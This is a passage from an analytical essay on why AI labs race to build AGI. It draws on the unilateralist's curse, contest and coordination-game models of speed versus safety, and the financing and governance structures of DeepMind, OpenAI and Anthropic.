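Even if every possible founder were altruistic, too many might join the race. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe situations in which any one of several well-meaning parties can do something that affects everyone. The parties judge separately whether to act, and they sometimes make mistakes. If the action is harmful, only one party has to misjudge it for the harm to happen.

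Suppose five people could each start an AGI lab, that starting one would be a mistake, and that each has a 20 percent chance of judging it right to go ahead. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

The average opinion in this group may be sensible, but the most favourable opinion decides what happens, and that opinion gets less reliable as the group grows. The same thing happens at auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, since nobody else thought the item was worth the price.

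The unilateralist's curse can arise even when no one is selfish or biased towards action. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, people are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but the pessimists' errors have no effect because staying out doesn't stop anyone else from acting.

Bostrom and colleagues give an example that is close to the AI race. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He feared a rival having the weapon more than he feared the weapon itself, so he confided in his colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British atomic bomb project.

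The curse doesn't fit AI founders perfectly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, while founders who believe their own lab must win think it matters who takes it. The curse can still apply if founders misjudge how careful they would be, because those who overrate themselves most are the most likely to join the race. Their errors probably aren't independent either, since many founders know one another and have read the same arguments. If all five made exactly the same mistake, the chance of anyone going ahead would be only 20 percent, but if one did, all five would.

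Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share what they know before deciding. They can correct for the curse by asking what they should believe if everyone else has looked at the same question and decided against it. Or they can leave the decision to the group, by a vote or through an existing institution. In 1974 American biologists stopped research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

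A vote among the AI labs would be a poor version of this remedy. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people never developed the means to take an action because they thought it was a bad idea. Leaving them out biases the vote towards going ahead. A vote among frontier labs would leave out everyone who decided not to found one, as well as the billions of people who would bear the risk.

The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everyone's agreement. If a slowdown requires every lab to join, the lab that thinks least of the idea can block it, even if its leaders have only the common good in mind. A mistaken founder can likewise start a race with the best intentions.

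*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects that the curse isn't a general flaw in acting alone, because people who know about it can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree in principle, but doubt that real people can do the necessary reasoning. Founders would have to treat other people's reluctance as evidence against their own judgment, and founders of technology companies often take pride in doing the opposite.

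*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the other objection, that people who defy the majority do a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes of those who defy the majority better than their failures. Ellsberg's leak is also less worrying than AGI because, even if it had been a mistake, it would have been unlikely to endanger everyone.

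### How people come to build what they fear

Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI, doubt that most of the founders reached their position by estimating the risk and acting on the estimate. In the essay from If Anyone Builds It that quotes Musk on joining the race, they accept that incentives matter. An engineer may think that the danger will be much the same whether or not they take the job, and the job pays extremely well. But Yudkowsky and Soares think this explanation is overstated, and they offer several that are more ordinary.

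People in AI have grown used to the risk. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent, and stressed that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers to anaesthetists, who for over two decades tolerated a death rate more than a hundred times today's, apparently because it looked low by health care standards.

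People who start companies are also more likely than most to overrate their chances, and Yudkowsky and Soares think AI executives get attached to a single appealing idea that seems to make the safety problem easy. They also doubt that everyone who talks about extinction feels it as a real prospect. They quote a remark from before OpenAI's founding that AI would probably end the world, but "in the meantime, there will be great companies", and find no grief or horror in it. Musk gave a reason for joining that reflects curiosity rather than altruism or greed. He said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

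Finally, the people who took the danger most seriously didn't start AI companies. Some people in 2015 thought that making superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching a rocket, and "none of them founded OpenAI." This selection resembles the unilateralist's curse, since in both cases the people who end up in charge are those who most easily believed things would turn out well.

Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the reason engineers now often give, that China will build AGI if they don't. Nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began, they say, and the founders' emails do point to Google as the rival. Although a new reason for an old decision does look like an excuse, the rivalry with China may be real, because Chinese labs are much stronger competitors now than they were in 2015.

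Much of this account is presented as guesswork. It also depends on the premise that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. If that's right, anyone who builds it must be deceiving themselves somehow, and psychology can explain how. If the risk is 15 percent and much of it would exist anyway, a founder might join the race without any self-deception. The comparison with bridges has a similar weakness. If a bridge engineer walks away, there is no bridge and no danger, but a founder who expects others to build AGI anyway might believe that joining lowers the risk from 20 percent to 10. Still, the industry as a whole can't defend itself this way, because the danger each lab calls inevitable comes from the other labs.

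Mowshowitz accepts more of Amodei's reasoning but thinks it leads to a bad bargain. He says Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. He thinks this would be worth doing if Anthropic's standards were high enough to prevent a catastrophe, but he calls them "still woefully inadequate". On his view, the careful lab's risk in the entry calculation is far higher than its founder thinks, and its entry does speed up the race. He adds that a company can raise standards while in second place or tied for first.

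Amodei replies that the race to the top means proving that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He agrees that a lab that isn't in the lead can also do this, but less powerfully. He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling the tension, and says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also promises that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

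### Telling sound judgment from self-serving belief

Asking leaders whether they are sincere won't reveal much about what drives them, since people can sincerely believe whatever suits them. They may not even be able to tell their own motives apart if fear of AI and hope of wealth feel like one thing. Ivan Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, writes that a "fear-greed complex" paralysed him when he worked at Anthropic three years earlier.

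It is more useful to look at what leaders do when the belief conflicts with their interests. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed nine ways he thought Anthropic had failed to act on its principles, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had helped safety at a commercial cost, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz, who sets out the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accepts that the choices were costly but thinks other considerations compelled several of them. The costs make it unlikely that safety is only marketing, but they don't show that Anthropic is right to be in the race, since a company could make all those sacrifices and still speed up its rivals too much.

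A clearer sign would be a promise to stop under conditions that outsiders can check. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI seems impossible is hard to test, because only he and his colleagues know what they believe. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous models, used to come closer. By Calvin's account, its third version dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right, since a lab that stopped alone might hand the lead to someone worse. But any lab that distrusts its rivals can make the same defence, however careless it is, so outsiders can't use it to identify a careful lab.

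Another test is whether a lab's leader would accept second place. A leader who mainly wanted to raise standards might accept slightly less influence in return for speeding up the field less. Calvin's list included an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which goes further than Amodei's view that the strategy still works to some extent from that position. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that this was among the things the company could have handled better. It would help to know what a rival would have to do for Anthropic's leaders to be comfortable finishing behind it, because if no change in the rival's safety practices would be enough, their distrust has little to do with safety.

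Rotblat met a test of this kind when he left the Manhattan Project. He had joined work on the atomic bomb because he feared Germany would build one, but later decided that he had overestimated that threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

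## How a prize for arriving first produces speed

Economists can use contest models to explain a race without assuming that anyone in it is vain, distrustful or sure of their own virtue. These models give good reason to think that a large enough prize would lead ordinary people to hurry. They help much less in deciding whether money or ego drives the people who run AI companies, because a wish for glory enters the equations in the same place as a wish for profit.

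### The simplest contest

Suppose $N$ labs compete for a prize worth $V$. In the standard version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock in 1980, each lab's chance of winning equals its share of everything the labs spend. If one lab spends $x$ and its rivals together spend $Y$, that lab's expected profit is

$$\frac{x}{x+Y}\,V - x$$

A little more spending raises the chance of winning by $Y/(x+Y)^2$ per unit spent. The lab keeps spending until the last unit brings in exactly one unit of expected prize:

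$$\frac{Y}{(x+Y)^2}\,V = 1$$

If the labs are identical, they all spend the same amount, so $Y=(N-1)x$ and the total is $Nx$. Putting these into the equation gives

$$x = V\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}$$

With a prize of 100, two labs spend 25 each, or 50 in all. Five labs spend 16 each, or 80 in all. Each lab spends less in the bigger field because its chance of winning is smaller, but the labs' total spending is a larger share of the prize's value.

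From the labs' point of view, nearly all of this effort is wasted. Each lab would win half the time whether both spent 25 or both spent 1, but at the lower level each lab's expected profit would be 49 instead of 25. If one lab spends 1, though, the other can spend 9, win nine times in ten and expect a profit of 81. And if a lab cuts its spending from 25 to 10 while its rival stays at 25, its expected profit falls from 25 to less than 19. So the labs hurry even though each wants only the prize and has no unusual traits.

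The result requires a reward for being first, and competition doesn't always provide one. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. If copying a finished AGI were cheap and safe, the prize for coming first would shrink, and firms would put less effort into winning it.

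### What changes when everyone can lose

In the simplest contest, the worst outcome is losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the possibility of disaster. In its model, several teams try to build the first AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about how the other teams are doing can also increase it.

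Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that even a disaster large enough to ruin the winner may not make everyone careful. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI below a critical market size, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, "so, they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a race between two powers, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out when each compares its options.

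A lab that is already racing also has reason to go too fast because others bear most of the added risk. Suppose three labs each have 100 at stake, and one can speed up, but doing so adds one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three. The added expected loss is 3, but the lab that speeds up bears only 1, so it will speed up for any gain above 1. The other 2 are a hazard externality, the part of the risk from one lab's speed that falls on others and that the lab therefore ignores. The true externality is far larger, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm own no part of any lab.

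It's unclear whether having more labs increases the risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it does, because splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety to speed. A year earlier one of the three, Polborn (2025), had found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model each player decides how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. The risk is highest with two players. With more players, one player's decision to loosen restrictions further is less likely to determine who wins, while that player's own loss from a catastrophe stays about the same. In an example where the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the risk is 6.7 percent with two players and just under 5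 percent with five.

The main difference between the two models is that Polborn's players can loosen their restrictions without giving anything up, while the firms in the later model must take resources away from safety to move faster. Frontier labs do both, so neither result is enough to determine how many labs would be safest.

### Whether racing is in a lab's interest

All of these models rest on assumed payoffs. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, published by the research group AI Impacts, objects that people often infer the payoffs from the behaviour, concluding that because the labs are racing, racing must be in their interest. Grace compares this to seeing chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play doesn't make it a chess tournament, and it may be a mistake. Grace also compares the AI race to several cities each hurrying to pull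 a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies do, when nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

The objection matters because people use the supposed race to excuse large risks to others and to dismiss attempts to coordinate as hopeless. If racing is a mistake even from a selfish point of view, incentives alone can't explain it, and overconfidence or rivalry becomes a better explanation.

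Two models show when Grace would be right. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, consider two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets $A$ and the second gets $B$. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability $q$, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost $c$ for the added danger. Accelerating against a country that keeps to the normal pace is worthwhile only if

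$$(0.5-q)(A-B) > c$$

With $A=100$, $B=20$ and $q=0.2$, the left side is 24. If the loss from the danger is less than 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and will both accelerate. If it is more, each would rather keep to the normal pace as long as the other does. This is a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the probability of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing against a rival who has paused stops being worthwhile once the probability of doom passes 10 percent. The threshold drops to 1 percent if doom is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both estimated the probability at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates they may well be in a coordination game.

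An example shows what this means in practice. Let winning be worth 100, doom −900, and either a general pause or a rival's safe victory 0. Suppose that whoever builds AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing doom, and that two builders are equally likely to finish first. One lab's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 0 | −180 |
| Lab builds | −100 | −140 |

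Dziuda makes the best reply to Grace, arguing that a lab is foolish to build if its rival pauses but better off building if its rival builds. If its rival is building, the lab already faces the full risk of doom, and building too at least gives it a chance at the prize. Racing can therefore be sensible for each lab even when every lab wishes the race had never begun.

The reply works only for a lab that joins a race already under way. It doesn't explain why the first lab started, and a personal explanation may account for that better. The reply also treats the rival's choice as fixed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a lab that ignores its own influence will underestimate the harm of racing. Finally, the table assumes that a second builder adds no danger. Joining gains the lab 40 in the right-hand column, but that gain disappears if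 joining raises the chance of doom by more than about four percentage points. A founder who misjudges such a small increase could join a race when staying out would be better, even against a rival who would never stop.

In a coordination game, the outcome depends heavily on trust. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each stop for good. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. But neither knows whether its rival is rational or what game theorists call a "crazy type", one that never stops. If trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes.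 If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, and both outcomes are stable. Only high trust makes an endless race between two rational firms unlikely.

Better monitoring doesn't always help firms stop racing. A firm that can quickly detect that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. The problem goes away when detection is very fast.

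In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading firm's capabilities exceed it. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and pacing are stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high. Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest capabilities, because it can then build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

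So in this model, even firms that consider only their own lost profits could in principle restrain themselves. If their leaders also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain, which is one way a leader's character could slow a race.

### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan's model, which earlier showed the effect of extra labs, also separates the effect of the prize from that of the hazard externality. It covers a takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs uses 5 percent of its computing for safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research.

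In the three-lab race described earlier, 50 percent of computing goes to capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule set to maximise the labs' joint payoff, capability research falls to 0.06 percent of computing, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. The joint payoff excludes everyone outside the labs, so even purely selfish labs would be better off under the rule. If the rule could delay AGI by no more than a year, the period would last 30 months and the risk would be 47 percent.

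Delay helps in this model because it gives safety research time to make later systems less dangerous. But a lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle, and for a racing lab it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the labs dislike waiting for their money. $\kappa$ is the strength of the contest, or how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets $r$ at 0.25 percent, $\kappa$ at 0.075 and $\pi$ at one half. With these values, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

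Under a common rule, the hurdle is $r$, or 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, and this hazard externality raises its hurdle to 0.75 percent. The contest adds 7.5 percentage points, for a total of about 8.3 percent, or 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

The externality matters more than that suggests, because the two forces multiply each other. Each lab counts only a third of the danger, which makes every private reason to hurry, including the prize, three times as strong. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent, and then removing the externality lowers it to 6 percent. If the externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, so the contest accounts for much less of the total drop. The table gives the contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule.

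| Risk at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower level of risk, the hazard externality explains slightly more than half on average. Both forces are structural, so the order in which we remove them doesn't affect whether ego or incentives better explain the race, but it does affect which incentive a reformer should tackle.

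One cautious lab achieves little alone. If a single lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. If the prize is small relative to what the labs have at stake anyway, rivals instead respond to slight restraint by speeding up. For similar reasons, Gan expects no slowdown from the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement that does not limit any lab's speed.

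Like the 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the 50 percent research share are Gan's assumptions. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would choose that share. The model can estimate how much a common rule would lengthen the takeoff period, but it can't show that a prize makes real labs go as fast as they do.

The results also vary considerably with the inputs. Halving $\pi$ without changing the contest's strength reduces capability research to about 8 percent and the risk to 49 percent. Raising $\pi$ to three quarters pushes research to the 95 percent limit. With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes labs settle on the assumed 50 percent. The direction of the effect is more robust than its size, since racing labs go faster than a common rule would allow in every case Gan reports. But labs in Gan's model can't adjust their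 pace as they watch one another, which is what keeps them from racing in Fudenberg and Koh's models. Their payoff also excludes revenue from customers.

### Where ego can enter the same equations

Suppose the winner of the simplest contest gets status as well as money, and values it at $S$. The prize is now $V+S$, and each lab spends

$$x = (V+S)\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}$$

Two labs competing for a prize worth 100 in money spend 25 each, and so do two labs competing for 60 in money and 40 in status. An outsider who could see only the labs' speed could not tell the two pairs apart.

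If the money were halved, the first pair would cut its spending to 12.5, but the second would cut it only to 17.5. In laboratory contests, the money is known. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports median spending 72 percent above the theoretical prediction, with enjoyment of winning as one of several possible explanations. But nobody knows $V$ for AGI to within a factor of ten, so nobody can calculate $S$ by subtraction.

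Ego could account for the same gap in Gan's model. Discounting and the hazard externality explain 0.75 points of the 8.3 percent hurdle, and the contest explains the rest. Gan calls the prize commercial, but the equations don't require that. If the commercial prize were a third as large, and winning itself were worth the other two thirds to each leader, the labs would choose the same 50 percent. Without that value from winning itself, they would choose about 8 percent and run a 49 percent risk. Ego would then be responsible for 26 points of risk, even though the labs would behave just as they do when the whole prize is commercial.

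Ego can also work through beliefs. A leader may have inflated odds of winning, for instance by thinking that money spent at their own lab does twice as much as money spent elsewhere. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) asks what such a bias does to effort and entry, and notes that scholars have given biases of this kind little attention. If every leader in the simplest contest has it, the equation becomes

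$$x = V\,\frac{2(N-1)}{(N+1)^2}$$

With a prize of 100, two overconfident labs spend 22 each instead of 25, because each thinks it is comfortably ahead and sees less need for extra effort. Five overconfident labs also spend 22 each, instead of 16, because the bias makes a crowded race look winnable. Each thinks it has a one in three chance and expects a profit of 11, but it actually has a one in five chance and loses about 2 on average. Overconfidence can therefore keep people in a race with an expected loss, which is the mistake Grace suspects, but it doesn't always speed them up.

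The last place ego could enter the model is the estimate of danger. A leader who believes their lab can handle a dangerous system will discount the risk, and in Gan's model a large enough discount makes the prize unnecessary. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough by themselves to push labs past the assumed 50 percent. The same would happen if the true chance were 75 percent but every leader believed it was 10 percent.

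Ego doesn't explain all of this. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of catastrophe. Those estimates aren't specific to a full-speed takeoff, for which they should be higher, but they suggest that a leader could discount the danger this much by agreeing with the rest of the field. Whether that is overconfidence depends on the true risk, which researchers disagree about.

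How much one leader's ego affects other labs depends on the model. In the simplest contest, if one of two leaders values winning at 140 and the other at 100, the first lab spends 34 and the second 24. Compared with a contest where both value winning at 100, the ambitious leader's lab speeds up by about a third and the other hardly changes. The enmity term in Armstrong and colleagues' model affects safety more directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that this term measures how a firm compares a disaster with a rival's victory. A leader who can't bear to lose to one particular person will see less reason to avoid the disaster. In *Racing to Ruin*, a leader's reputation for never stopping is enough to keep a rational rival going, even if the reputation is false.

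The spillover is strongest in Polborn's model. A player who is stricter about safety than the loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players therefore match one another, and the level of safety they can sustain depends only on whoever values winning most. In the earlier example, two players who valued winning a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe ran a 6.7 percent risk. If one comes to value winning twice as much, the other becomes equally reckless and the risk rises to 12 percent. These figures are for the safest equilibria, and complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too.

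Replacing the more ambitious leader with someone like the other would bring the risk back down to 6.7 percent, whereas replacing the less ambitious one with someone entirely selfless would change nothing. Even so, an observer would see two very different people behaving identically and might well conclude that the situation was responsible.

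## Investors, the cost of computing and company control

In contest models, labs can chase the prize or ignore it. Real labs have to pay for computing long before they build AGI, and most raise the money by promising investors a share of the prize. That gives investors some power over the pace of the race. But at most of the leading American labs, ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, and the labs whose founders are hardest to remove are racing as hard as the others.

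### How the need for computing becomes a need for growth

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how language models improve when training uses more computing. They found that a model's loss $L$, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls with the amount of computing $C$ roughly as

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

At that rate, each 10 percent reduction in the loss requires about eight times as much computing as before. Researchers have since found ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing, but labs have mostly used these methods to build more capable models.

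Kaplan and McCandlish later co-founded Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus the company published in October, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic has about $800 billion in computing commitments. It had raised $141 billion by then and still had $131 billion of it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the November stock market listing and a private share sale alongside it brought in about $117 billion more after costs. Together, this cash would cover less than a third of the commitments. Paying the rest would take all of Anthropic's revenue for about eight years at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter, so the company has to grow to pay for what it has already ordered.

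OpenAI's position is similar, though the available figures are older. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, the company was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

People who buy Anthropic's shares are also paying for growth. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. It sold shares to the public at $83 each in November, and they closed their first day of trading at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*). Scripps News put the value at the start of trading higher, at $1.5 trillion (*Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). At either valuation, buyers paid about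 20 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, which makes sense only if they expect that revenue to multiply.

Growth, in turn, depends on having one of the best models. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's 45 percent revenue growth over three months disappointing. He attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals', including OpenAI's. Customers can switch quickly, so a lab that falls behind for a few months can lose sales within the same quarter. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. This gives the company a commercial reason to hurry towards a step that Amodei wants the industry to approach slowly.

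Large commitments to rent computing make caution expensive, because a lab owes the rent whether or not it is training a model. Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, which also owns a competing AI lab, and The State of AI puts the reported price at about $1.25 billion a month through 2029. Leaving those machines idle for six weeks would waste about $1.7 billion, but a delay in training would cost less than that because Anthropic could use them to serve customers or study safety.

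The companies' immediate need for cash is easy to exaggerate. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, although the Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to spend its first years on the stock market losing billions and asking for patience. The financial pressure on Anthropic comes mostly from what it has promised to buy next. Google and Meta can pay for much of their computing from advertising profits, so outside investors have less power over them from the start.

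Some investors are also suppliers or rivals. Broadcom sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers financing to help it pay the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, Zinner reports. Google bought about $10 billion worth. The State of AI reports that Google already held roughly 14 percent of Anthropic. If so, Google would get about 14 percent of the prize if Anthropic won the race, so beating Anthropic would gain it only the other 86 percent. That slightly weakens Google's reason to race. But Google also sells computing to Anthropic, and sells more when the race speeds up.

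### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

The ethics board that DeepMind's founders had demanded from Google met in August 2015 and seems never to have met again. At the time, Google was reorganising itself under a parent company, Alphabet, and the founders hoped to turn DeepMind into a separate company with its own legal protections. Parmy Olson revealed the negotiations in the Wall Street Journal in 2021 and returned to them in *Supremacy*. She reports that the founders considered a legal form used by nonprofits. They argued that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The talks lasted years, and in April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended them.

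DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. An independent DeepMind would have had to replace Alphabet's money and Google's computers, which were the main reason Hassabis had chosen Google over Musk. Hassabis kept his job and a good deal of freedom in research, but Google had the final say. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both.

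The timing of that merger is evidence about what sets the pace. Google had owned DeepMind for nine years, and for most of that time it was slow to release its best language models. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a history of the AI business for the AI Now Institute, says Google held back a chatbot like OpenAI's partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. When ChatGPT took off at the end of 2022, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out a competing product. It faced new competition under the same chief executive, the same owners and the same DeepMind leader. This is close to the second test described earlier, in which the same leader faces new circumstances, and it favours the structural explanation. But the pressure came more from a rival than from shareholders, who could have demanded a chatbot at any time.

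### OpenAI from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders had no investors to please when they announced the lab in December 2015, and they promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI kept that promise while donations could pay for the computing. After the talks with Musk failed, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that was to go to the nonprofit.

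A cap that high does little to slow a lab down. Someone who had invested $1 billion would gain from further growth until they had received $100 billion, so in nearly every case they would have the same reasons as an ordinary shareholder to want OpenAI to build AGI quickly. The cap would have mattered mainly if OpenAI had built AGI and earned an enormous fortune from it, because it affected who would own that fortune.

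In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement, including the cap, with a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

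By then, the nonprofit's authority had survived two challenges. One was Altman's removal and return in 2023. The other was a set of earlier restructuring proposals. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist interviewed by Stokel-Walker, says they would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants, with little real control over the business. She thinks the final settlement, which OpenAI reached with California's attorney general, protects the nonprofit better. The attorney general has legal power over charities in the state. So an outside official probably did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than OpenAI's own rules did.

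The new structure still depends heavily on the people in it. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Aprill says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two people are partly insulated from this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee steps in. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) expects OpenAI to ask for looser terms if its structure keeps it from listing on the stock market at a good price. If that happens, investors will have changed the rules by offering less for the shares, without needing a vote.

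### Anthropic's trust and its new shareholders

Anthropic's founders, who had worked at OpenAI, chose a different structure for their own company. They organised it as a public benefit corporation, which allows directors to consider the public as well as shareholders. They then added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 article from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that the founders wanted a legal design that could commit the company to safety while letting investors profit. The Trust can now appoint four of the seven directors.

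The Trust has the right to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, but it didn't have a majority in October 2026, shortly before the listing. One of its four seats was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. Outsiders also can't check exactly how secure the Trust is, because Anthropic hasn't published the agreement that governs it. Fortune reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could end the Trust.

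The listing on 19 November shifted power from investors towards the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters shareholders decide, but has no claim on profits. The seven co-founders hold it through a jointly owned company. Anthropic warns public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, it follows the public vote. The share lapses once the jointly owned company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

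Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it after that. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

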